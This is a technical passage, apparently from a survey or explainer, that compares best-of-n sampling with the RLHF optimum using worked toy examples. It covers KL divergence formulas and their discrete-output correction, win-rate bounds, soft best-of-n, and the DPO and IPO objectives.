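When individual responses have non-negligible probability, best-of-n and the reference model sometimes produce the same one. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). In the toy case, the win rate is 0.783 at n = 4. Gui and colleagues show that n/(n + 1) always lies between the win rate with ties counted as losses and the win rate with ties counted as full wins, which are 0.687 and 0.879 here. As n grows, the toy win rate approaches 0.95, because the reference model produces D a tenth of the time and each of those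 ties counts as half a win.

In these comparisons, the response with the higher reward model score always wins. People are less consistent. If annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula with exactly the toy rewards, they would prefer best-of-4 to the reference model about 70% of the time, compared with 78% when the reward model's scores decide the winner.

### The distance from the reference model

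The KL divergence of best-of-n also has a short formula. We can derive it by arranging all responses from worst to best on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability under π_ref. Drawing from the reference model is then the same as picking a point on the line uniformly at random. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost one.

All n points lie to the left of u with probability uⁿ, so the kept point has density n · u^(n−1). The original density is 1 everywhere. If the segments are so short that one can treat the line as continuous, the divergence is

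KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u],

where E[log u] is the average of log u for the kept point. The probability that −log u exceeds some value t is the probability that u lies below e^(−t), which is e^(−nt). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. So E[log u] = −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A rougher argument explains the size of the result. Sampling only from the top 1/n of the reference model's responses would give a divergence of exactly log n, because it multiplies the probabilities of those responses by n and removes all others. The best of n draws sometimes falls outside the top 1/n, so best-of-n has a smaller divergence, and the gap approaches one nat as n grows.

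The strict version can also be run as a procedure, which Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat" and compare with best-of-n. It draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. With the threshold at the top quarter, it needs four draws on average, wins 87.5% of the time and has a divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 uses the same average number of draws and wins 80% of the time, but its divergence is only 0.64 nats. To stay within 0.64 nats, rewind-and-repeat would have to accept the top 53% of responses, and its win rate would fall to 74%. Rewind-and-repeat therefore gets more reward for a given amount of sampling, while best-of-n gets more for a given divergence.

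Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, each doubling of the samples adds only about 0.7 nats. By the formula, best-of-64 reaches 3.2 nats, and the 2,048 samples in Stiennon and colleagues' largest experiment reach 6.6. Reaching 10 nats takes about e¹¹, or 60,000, samples. In *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), a post for OpenAI, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao call this the main limitation of best-of-n. They compare against 10 nats because reinforcement learning in their summarisation work had typically reached about that divergence before the true objective started to decline.

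When n is small, each extra sample changes the divergence by a large step. Going from one sample to two adds 0.19 nats, and a third sample adds another 0.24. No whole number of samples gives a divergence of 0.3 nats, whereas β can take any value. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) therefore describe n as a coarse control on the divergence. The formula for the probabilities still works with an exponent of 2.5, but there is no obvious way to carry out best-of-n with a fractional n.

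### Where the formula overstates the distance

For the toy case at n = 4, the formula gives 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636 nats. The exact divergence, computed from the four probabilities, is

0.0256 · log(0.0256/0.4) + 0.2145 · log(0.2145/0.3) + 0.4160 · log(0.4160/0.2) + 0.3439 · log(0.3439/0.1) = 0.587 nats.

The difference arises because Hilton and Gao gave the formula for continuous distributions, in which no single outcome has a positive probability. Every language model violates this condition. Papers on language models, including the 2020 summarisation paper and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), nevertheless treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that for discrete outputs it is only an upper bound on the divergence.

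The proof compares the position of the kept point with the response it belongs to. Within a segment, the kept point is more likely to be near the right end than the left. This unevenness adds to the divergence between the two densities on the line, but it doesn't affect the output because every point in the segment stands for the same response. Averaging the density over each segment may therefore lower the divergence but can't raise it. The exact reduction is a sum over responses, where each term is the response's probability under best-of-n times the divergence between the kept point's density within that response's segment and a uniform density.

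The gap is small when every segment is short. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For example, suppose the most likely answer to a prompt has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. Then δ is about 2 in 10 billion, and at n = 64 the formula is off by less than two millionths of a nat.

The gap becomes large once n is big enough that the n samples almost always include the best response. The policy then hardly changes as n grows, and its divergence levels off at log(1/ε), where ε is the best response's probability under π_ref, while the formula keeps rising without limit. The simplest example in the paper has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The policy's divergence cannot exceed log 2 = 0.69 nats in this case, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64.

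The divergence can also rise in stages. In another of the paper's constructed cases, the best of five responses has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, best-of-n soon selects the second-best response almost every time, and the divergence levels off near log 4, or 1.39 nats. It stays near that value until n approaches 10,000 and the best response starts to appear, then climbs towards 9.21 nats.

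Gui and colleagues consider the gap negligible in practice because a prompt normally has a vast number of possible responses, each improbable. That argument is reasonable for essays and long explanations but fails for prompts with one dominant answer. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts from the Alpaca dataset, including "What is the capital of France?", and found that the formula was already loose at about 20 samples on the more predictable prompts. They picked these prompts by hand, so the test shows that the problem occurs with real models but not how often.

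Ties can produce the same error even when every response is long and unlikely. Suppose a program marks each solution to a maths problem as right or wrong, and the model is right 30% of the time. Best-of-n then only shifts probability from the group of wrong solutions to the group of right ones, and its divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats, however many different solutions the model can write.

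To correct for the gap without knowing the whole distribution, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses only the probability ε_n that the reference model gives to the response best-of-n returned. A language model can report this number directly. The estimator is

(1 − ε_n)^n · [ log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε_n) − (n − 1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε_n)^n ] · log( [ 1 − (1 − ε_n)^n ] / ε_n ).

The estimate treats the returned response as if it were the best one possible, with a segment of length ε_n at the right end of the line. The second part of the expression is that segment's exact contribution, and the first part treats the rest of the line as continuous. The estimate varies from run to run because the returned response does, so one has to average it over several runs.

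| n | Exact win rate | n/(n + 1) | Exact KL | log n − (n − 1)/n | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.157 | 0.193 | 0.191 |
| 4 | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.587 | 0.636 | 0.622 |
| 8 | 0.871 | 0.889 | 1.124 | 1.204 | 1.157 |
| 16 | 0.921 | 0.941 | 1.677 | 1.835 | 1.707 |
| 64 | 0.950 | 0.985 | 2.293 | 3.175 | 2.294 |

In the toy case, the estimator removes less than a third of the standard formula's error at n = 4 and nearly all of it at n = 64, so it helps most where the formula is least accurate. The estimate never exceeds the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average also never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

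The correction favours best-of-n. Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. Published curves that use the standard formula overstate the divergence of best-of-n, which makes it look less efficient than it is.

### Scores for every n from one batch

The formulas give the win rate and the distance, but the actual quality of the selected responses has to be measured. The direct method is to run best-of-n many times, score the selected responses with a second, more trusted measure, and average the results. Each run at n = 64 uses 64 samples to produce one data point, and a different n requires new runs.

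An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a cheaper method. Draw N responses once, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest. Then average the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of n responses. There is no need to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the responses by reward, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Response i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such subsets out of C(N, n) in total, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the second scores, and response i has the weight

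C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

Suppose that N = 5 and that a second reward model gives the sorted responses scores of 2, 5, 4, 7 and 6.

| Rank by the first reward model | Second score | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
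| 5 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Estimated score** | | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Five samples give an estimate for each n from 1 to 5. Each estimate is correct on average over repeated batches, because every subset of n responses is itself a fair run of best-of-n. Single estimates become less reliable as n approaches N. At n = 5 the estimate depends entirely on one response, so the small drop from 6.2 to 6.0 could easily be chance. Drawing many more samples than the largest n makes the estimates more reliable, as does averaging over many questions, which the method in *WebGPT* includes.

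If the reward model that selects the responses also judged them, the estimate would never fall as n increased, whatever people thought of the answers. *WebGPT* instead used a validation reward model trained on a separate part of the comparison data. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. *WebGPT* predicts in its appendix that these scores would be too optimistic for much larger n, because such strong selection would eventually exploit errors that the two reward models share.

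## How close best-of-n comes to the RLHF optimum

In the toy case, best-of-4 and the RLHF optimum at β = 1 have almost the same average reward (2.078 and 2.084), but the RLHF optimum returns both the worst response, A, and the best one, D, more often. How closely the two methods agree in other cases depends on how each one changes a response's probability based on its reward.

### One family of policies

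Both methods multiply each response's probability under π_ref by a factor that depends only on its reward and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Gui and colleagues therefore place them in a single family:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · f(r(y)) / (normalising constant),

where f never decreases as the reward rises.

| Policy | f |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 |
| RLHF optimum | exp(r/β) |
| Best-of-n | Q_x^(n−1) |
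| Filtering by a reward threshold | 0 below the threshold, 1 above it |

The entry for best-of-n, like the formula n · Q_x^(n−1) · π_ref, assumes that any one response has negligible probability. The factor for RLHF is the same function of the reward on every prompt, whereas the factor for best-of-n changes with the prompt because Q_x does.

No policy in the family changes the relative probability of two responses with equal rewards. Two members can differ only in how much probability they give to each level of reward, so one can compare them by their reward distributions alone. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use this to show that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from π_ref equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

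### The reward that best-of-n optimises

The formula for the tilted distribution also works backwards. Given a policy π, one can ask which reward would make it the RLHF optimum. *InfAlign* (2024), a paper on training models for the procedure that will later select their outputs, gives the answer:

R(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Any constant can be added to this reward without changing the optimum. The only requirement is that π never produces a response that π_ref cannot produce, and best-of-n satisfies it. Take β = 1 and insert the best-of-n formula:

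R(y) = log( n · Q_x(y)^(n−1) ) = log n + (n − 1) log Q_x(y).

The term log n is a constant, so best-of-n is the policy that maximises

E_π[ (n − 1) log Q_x(y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

We can check this with the numbers from the derivation of the KL formula. Under best-of-n, the average of log Q_x is −1/n, so the first term of the objective is −(n − 1)/n. Subtracting the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, leaves −log n. The maximum of the objective should be log Z. Here Z is the average of u^(n−1) over u from 0 to 1, which is 1/n, so log Z is also −log n.

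Best-of-n is thus an exact RLHF optimum for a different reward. Dividing the objective by n − 1 gives a reward of log Q_x with a penalty weight of 1/(n − 1), so drawing more samples has the same effect as lowering β. Because best-of-n maximizes this objective, no policy with the same divergence has a higher average log Q_x.

Because of the logarithm, best-of-n works mainly by avoiding poor responses. The logarithm is −4.61 at the 1st percentile of the reference model's responses, −0.69 at the median and 0 at the top. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the median gains 3.9, compared with only 0.69 for moving it from the median to the top.

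With a few likely responses, the link through log Q_x is only approximate. Using 3 log Q_x as the reward in the toy case gives D a probability of 0.267, but best-of-4 returns it with probability 0.344. The exact substitute reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the best-of-4 and reference probabilities. Shifted so that A has 0, it is 2.41 for B, 3.48 for C and 3.98 for D, compared with original rewards of 1, 2 and 3. (Developers can also train a model on a reward of this kind, to build best-of-n into its weights.)

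The two methods produce the same policy if the original reward equals a constant plus β(n − 1) log Q_x. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when no two samples tie, this is the only case in which they do. Under this condition, the reward has a maximum, and the amounts by which responses fall short of it are exponentially distributed with mean β(n − 1). For β = 1 and n = 4, the average response would score 3 points below the maximum, with scores most concentrated just below the maximum and a long tail of low ones.

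A finite set of responses cannot satisfy the condition exactly, but the error can be very small. For d equally likely responses with rewards of this form, the divergence between the two policies is about n / (8(n − 2)d²) when n is at least 4. With n = 10 and 100 responses, the divergence is about 0.000016 nats. There is no particular reason to expect reward models to produce such scores, so in practice it matters how much the methods differ when the condition fails.

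### Almost the best possible win rate

Without ties, a response with rank score Q_x beats a random draw from the reference model with probability Q_x. A policy's win rate is therefore its average rank score. Maximising the win rate at a given KL divergence is the RLHF problem again, with Q_x as the reward. Gui and colleagues derive the solution,

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(c · Q_x(y)) / Z,

where the constant c grows with the divergence allowed. Because rank scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both quantities have short formulas:

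win rate W = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c, KL = c · W − log( (e^c − 1)/c ).

For each n, one can find the c that gives the same divergence as best-of-n and compare the win rates.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.6667 | 0.6759 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.8000 | 0.8040 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.8889 | 0.8897 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is 0.9 percentage points, and it soon becomes negligible. It shrinks because, as n grows, nearly all the responses that best-of-n returns have rank scores Q_x near 1, where log Q_x is close to Q_x − 1. Tilting by (n − 1) log Q_x then becomes almost the same as tilting by (n − 1) Q_x.

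Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is "essentially optimal" in the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They assume continuous rewards, but the conclusion also roughly holds in the toy case, where best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.783 and the highest possible win rate at the same KL divergence is 0.785.

Choosing win rate as the goal matters more than assuming continuity. Win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. Gui and colleagues accept that this makes it the wrong goal when the size of a win is itself meaningful. For example, if the reward is the number of software tests a program passes, a developer would rather go from two to nine than from eight to nine.

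### Average reward and the square root of the divergence

For average reward, a normal distribution makes an exact calculation possible. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Multiplying the density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + s²/β. The divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared shift divided by 2s², so

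gain = s²/β, KL = s²/(2β²), and therefore gain = s · √(2 · KL).

For general rewards this relation holds only approximately, at large β, but for normal rewards it is exact at every β. The tilted distribution has the highest average reward for its divergence, so best-of-n cannot have a higher average reward at the same divergence. The gain of best-of-n is the expected maximum of n normal draws, which statisticians have tabulated.

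| n | KL (nats) | Gain of best-of-n, in units of s | Gain of RLHF at the same KL | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 92% |
| 64 | 3.175 | 2.344 | 2.520 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.241 | 3.438 | 94% |

For large n, the expected maximum is roughly s · √(2 log n) and the divergence is roughly log n − 1, so both methods gain roughly s · √(2 × divergence) in reward. Best-of-n's share of the optimum's gain approaches 100%, but very slowly.

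Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a bound of this form applies to every policy, however a developer obtains it. The rewards need not be normal. They only need sub-Gaussian tails, which means that for some σ and every number t,

log E_ref[ exp( t(r − μ) ) ] ≤ σ²t²/2,

where E_ref is the average under π_ref. The bound follows from a result about the KL-regularised objective, that no policy can exceed β log Z. With t = 1/β, the sub-Gaussian condition says that β log Z is at most μ + σ²/(2β). Any policy π therefore satisfies

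E_π[r] − μ ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + σ²/(2β).

This is true for every β, so one can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, β = σ/√(2 · KL). The result is

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

Experimenters had seen gains proportional to √KL with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Mroueh showed that a better algorithm cannot beat that rate, because the limit comes from the distribution of rewards under the reference model. Heavier-tailed rewards permit larger gains but also make an inaccurate reward model more dangerous. The constant σ² can be larger than the variance, so the RLHF optimum in the toy case can gain slightly more than s · √(2 · KL).

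The same argument limits win rates. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, rescale rewards to rank scores and obtain an upper bound of 0.5 + √(KL/2). Evenly spread rank scores satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition with σ² equal to their variance, 1/12, which lowers the bound to 0.5 + √(KL/6). At the KL divergence of best-of-2, this bound is 0.679, just above the true maximum of 0.676.

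Best-of-n and the RLHF optimum can have similar average rewards but different reward distributions. When rewards are normally distributed, tilting shifts the distribution without changing its width, while the best of 64 draws varies less than half as much as a single draw. If the two policies have equal divergence from π_ref, the identity J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*) implies that the divergence of best-of-n from the optimum equals its shortfall in reward divided by β. That is 0.11 nats at n = 4, 0.44 at n = 64 and 0.67 at n = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly with n even as the ratio of the two policies' reward gains approaches 1.

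### Long responses

Yang and colleagues compare the RLHF policy with best-of-n as responses get longer. They assume that a model draws each of a response's m tokens independently from the same distribution p, and that the response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The RLHF policy may diverge from the model by at most δ nats per token, and best-of-n uses n = exp(mδ) samples, so each policy's total divergence from the model is at most mδ nats. As m grows, the divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

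The proof depends on the proportions of different tokens in a response. A response with proportions v, instead of the expected p, occurs with probability about exp(−m · KL(v ‖ p)). Among exp(mδ) samples, we can therefore expect proportions up to a divergence of about δ from p, and hardly any beyond that. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest reward among these, so it finds by search what RLHF finds for a single token, the distribution with the highest reward within δ nats of p.

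Suppose that each token is good or bad with equal probability and that the reward is the number of good tokens. If δ is 0.0823 nats, the RLHF optimum makes each token good with probability 0.7, so it averages 70 good tokens out of 100. Best-of-n uses exp(8.23), or about 3,745, samples, and the best of them averages 67.8 good tokens. The divergence between the two policies is at most 0.84 nats, or 0.008 per token.

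The example also shows the theorem's main weakness as a guide to practice, which is that n has to grow exponentially with the length. For 1,000 tokens at the same δ, best-of-n needs about 5 × 10³⁵ samples. With a realistic 64 samples at the same length, δ is only 0.004. Neither policy then moves far from π_ref per token, so it is unsurprising that they differ little per token.

Dividing by m also hides differences between whole responses. RLHF chooses every token independently, so the number of good tokens in a response has a standard deviation of 4.6. Best-of-n selects complete responses, which makes the tokens depend on one another, and the standard deviation is about 1.6. Yang and colleagues conjecture that large deviations from the average reward also become rare at the same rate under both policies. The example counts against this, because the RLHF policy writes a response with 60 or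 fewer good tokens about 2% of the time, while best-of-n does so only if all 3,745 samples are that poor, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁸.

Yang and colleagues also report numerical checks on small problems with random reference distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the best-of-n and RLHF policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The low divergences may partly reflect how the rewards were generated. In their setup, the reward is the logarithm of a probability distribution q. If q is made by drawing uniform random numbers and rescaling them to add up to 1, the reward is a constant plus the logarithm of a uniform number, which is exactly the form for which best-of-n and RLHF coincide. Normally distributed rewards would give a divergence of 0.44 nats at n = 64.

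Real tokens depend on the text before them, so Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to the case where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens. The reward in their version is a sum of terms that each depend on a short stretch of text. A penalty for repeating words can be written as such a sum, but a reward for an essay whose conclusion follows from its opening cannot. The number of samples is still exp(mδ), and the divergence per token still goes to zero.

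For a finite number of samples, Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the RLHF optimum whose divergence from π_ref is log n. The result assumes that rewards lie between −M and M. The bound can be very loose: in the toy case with n = 4 and rewards shifted to run from −1.5 to 1.5, it is more than 1,000 nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.4.

### A softer selection rule

A small change to best-of-n removes the need for long responses or special rewards. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), Verdun and colleagues draw n responses as usual but choose one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). With n = 2 and β = 1, the probability of choosing a response equals the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer it to the other.

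Its probability for a response y is

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · E[ 1 / A_n ],

where A_n is the average of exp(r/β) over the n samples, one of which is y. As n grows, A_n settles at the average over the whole reference model, which is Z. The probability therefore approaches π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, the tilted distribution. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove this limit for bounded rewards, provided that the selection rule and the RLHF objective use the same β.

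Verdun and colleagues add a rate. The divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + v/n),

where v is the variance of exp(r/β) under π_ref divided by the square of its mean. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they show that no faster rate holds in general. In the toy case, v is 1.44 at β = 1, which limits the divergence to 0.31 nats at n = 4 and 0.09 at n = 16.

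The number of samples required rises steeply as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, about 140 samples are enough to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats at β = 0.5, but the same guarantee takes about 550,000 at β = 0.1. When β is small, the optimum favors responses that the reference model rarely produces, and soft best-of-n, like ordinary best-of-n, can return only a response it has sampled.

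Aminian and colleagues describe how soft best-of-n behaves at the limits of n and β. It becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero with n fixed, and the RLHF optimum as n grows with β fixed. Taking both limits, in either order, gives the policy that always returns the best response. A very large β makes the selection random, which restores the reference model.

They also show that β limits how far the policy can diverge from π_ref when n is large. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of soft best-of-n from π_ref is at most log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−1/β)) ). This bound never exceeds 1/β, so at β = 0.5 the divergence stays below 2 nats for any n. The general upper bound for ordinary best-of-n keeps growing with n.

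In an example from Verdun and colleagues, ordinary best-of-4 achieves only two-thirds of the reward gain possible at its divergence from the reference model. The reference model produces three responses with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so its average reward is 0.086. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.239 at a divergence of 0.425 nats, while the RLHF optimum at the same divergence reaches 0.318. Best-of-4 falls short because it moves much of the probability to the second response, which is better than the first but far worse than the third. In this example, best-of-n becomes close to optimal only at around 50 samples.

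### Where the two methods differ

Multiplying every reward by ten has no effect on best-of-n, but in RLHF it is equivalent to dividing β by ten. In the toy case at β = 1, this raises D's probability from 43% to more than 99.9%. A developer who switches to a reward model with a different scale therefore has to choose a new β but can keep the same n.

The scale of the rewards also varies between prompts, and the two methods distribute their divergence differently as a result. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another. At β = 1, RLHF has a divergence of 0.125 nats on the first prompt and 2 nats on the second, and raises the expected reward by 0.25 and 4. Its average gain is 2.13, for an average divergence of 1.06 nats. Best-of-7 has a divergence of 1.09 nats on both prompts and gains 0.68 and 2.70, an average of 1.69.

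Most of the difference comes from how RLHF allocates divergence across prompts. If it also had to use 1.06 nats on each prompt, it would average 1.82. Moving further on the second prompt makes sense if there is really more to gain there, but not if the reward model merely gives more extreme scores on some topics than on others, since the extra divergence would then reflect an artefact of the scoring. When the measure is win rate, the best allocation is an equal divergence on every prompt, because rank scores have the same distribution on all of them.

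Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, whereas RLHF has no such cap, and this difference matters most for the highest-scoring responses. With normally distributed rewards and a KL divergence of 0.636 nats from the base model for both methods, best-of-4 makes a response five standard deviations above the mean almost 4 times as likely, while RLHF makes it about 150 times as likely. The response is exceptional if its score is correct, but if the score is an error, RLHF exploits that error far more than best-of-4 does.

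At the bottom of the reward range, by contrast, best-of-n changes probabilities more than RLHF does. For a response at the 1st percentile, RLHF multiplies the probability by 0.04 and best-of-4 by 0.000004. Mroueh derives best-of-n formulas for other measures of divergence, including two that are sensitive to changes at opposite ends of the range. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared distance of the probability ratio π/π_ref from 1, is sensitive to responses that have become much more likely. The reversed KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is sensitive to responses that have nearly disappeared.

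| Normal rewards, both policies at 3.17 nats | Best-of-64 | RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared divergence | 31 | 571 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 58.8 | 3.17 |

Gui and colleagues point out that policies with the same KL divergence can behave very differently. During training, a developer also has to estimate the divergence from a finite sample of responses, and an optimiser that relies on this estimate may exploit its errors. Gui and colleagues count it as an advantage that best-of-n limits the divergence through n, without estimating it.

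### The toy case at equal divergence

At β = 1 and n = 4, best-of-n has a higher win rate than the RLHF optimum (0.783 against 0.770, counting ties as half) but a slightly lower average reward. Its divergence is also higher, at 0.587 nats against 0.536. Lowering β to 0.948 gives the RLHF optimum the same divergence as best-of-4. The last row of the table shows the policy with the highest win rate at that divergence. The human preference column assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the toy rewards.

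| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | Average reward | Win rate | Preferred by people to π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.026 | 0.215 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 0.587 | 2.078 | 0.783 | 69.7% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 0.536 | 2.084 | 0.770 | 69.3% |
| RLHF, β = 0.948 | 0.076 | 0.163 | 0.312 | 0.449 | 0.587 | 2.134 | 0.781 | 70.2% |
| Highest win rate | 0.047 | 0.180 | 0.385 | 0.388 | 0.587 | 2.115 | 0.785 | 70.2% |

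At equal divergence, RLHF leads by 0.056 in average reward, and best-of-4 leads by 0.2 percentage points in win rate. People would prefer RLHF responses to the reference model's half a percentage point more often than they would prefer best-of-4 responses to the reference model's, a difference that would take tens of thousands of comparisons to detect. The two policies differ most clearly in how often they return A, the worst response. RLHF returns A about three times as often as best-of-4, but this is offset because it also returns D more often.

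## Other preference-training objectives as versions of the same one

Most newer preference-training methods reweight the reference model according to reward, as best-of-n and RLHF do. They differ mainly in how they turn preferences into a reward, which divergence they use to keep the policy near the reference model, and how they search for the optimum.

| Method | What it rewards | Penalty | Search for the optimum |
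|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | r | β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Sample from the policy, score, update |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | r, without a separate reward model | β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Fit the policy to stored comparisons |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | Probability of winning a comparison | β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Fit the policy to stored comparisons |
| DPO with another divergence | r | Forward KL and others | Fit the policy to stored comparisons |
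| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | r divided by its spread within a group of samples | β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Sample from the policy, score, update |
| Best-of-n | (n − 1) log Q_x | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Select from n samples of π_ref |

### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues removed both the separate reward model and the sampling loop in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They start from the tilted distribution and solve its formula for the reward:

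r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so Z, which nobody can compute, cancels:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( β log( π*(a) / π_ref(a) ) − β log( π*(b) / π_ref(b) ) ).

The probability of a human choice now depends only on the two policies. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

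loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ).

In the toy case at β = 1, the optimal policy makes D 4.27 times as likely as π_ref does, and C 1.57 times as likely. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1, the reward gap between D and C, so the policy's predicted probability that people choose D over C is 73%. Before training, π equals π_ref and the predicted probability is 50% for every pair. Training on a comparison then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

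DPO training computes the probabilities of stored responses under two models, without generating any text. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF with almost no tuning. They left open how a DPO policy generalises beyond its training data, compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward model.

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the comparisons cover the responses that the policy might write, the network can represent π*, and training finds the minimum of the loss.

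DPO also regularises poorly when preferences are nearly certain. If every annotator prefers D to C, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so minimising it drives the probability of C to zero, whatever the value of β. A reward model trained on the same data has no finite optimum either, but in practice its training stops at a finite gap, and β then limits how far the policy follows the reward. For this reason, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation that DPO gives up.

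### A general objective

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) placed RLHF and DPO in a wider family, which they called Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. The policy's response y competes with a response y′ from a fixed opponent μ, and the objective is

J_Ψ(π) = E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ can be any function that never decreases. Averaging over the opponent's responses leaves one number for each y, which takes the place of the reward. The optimum is therefore a tilted distribution again:

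π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z, with R(y) = E_μ[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ].

The logit transform, Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ), is the inverse of the sigmoid. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, it turns the probability that y beats y′ back into r(y) − r(y′). The average of r(y′) is the same for every y and doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so this choice of Ψ gives the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

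The logit also explains why near-certain preferences cause trouble. When a response's chance of winning rises from 95% to 99.9%, its logit rises from 2.94 to 6.91, about as much as if its chance had gone from 50% to 98%. Azar and colleagues proposed using the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO. With the identity, the same change is an increase of only 0.049. All of IPO's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even unanimous annotators cannot change the relative probability of two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/β). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

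Like DPO, IPO needs only stored comparisons. Its loss is

loss = ( log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2β) )².

Each comparison sets a target of 1/(2β) for the winner's lead. If D beats C in 73.1% of their comparisons, the targets partly cancel, and the average target for D's lead over C is 0.231/β. If D always wins, the target is 0.5/β, which is still finite.

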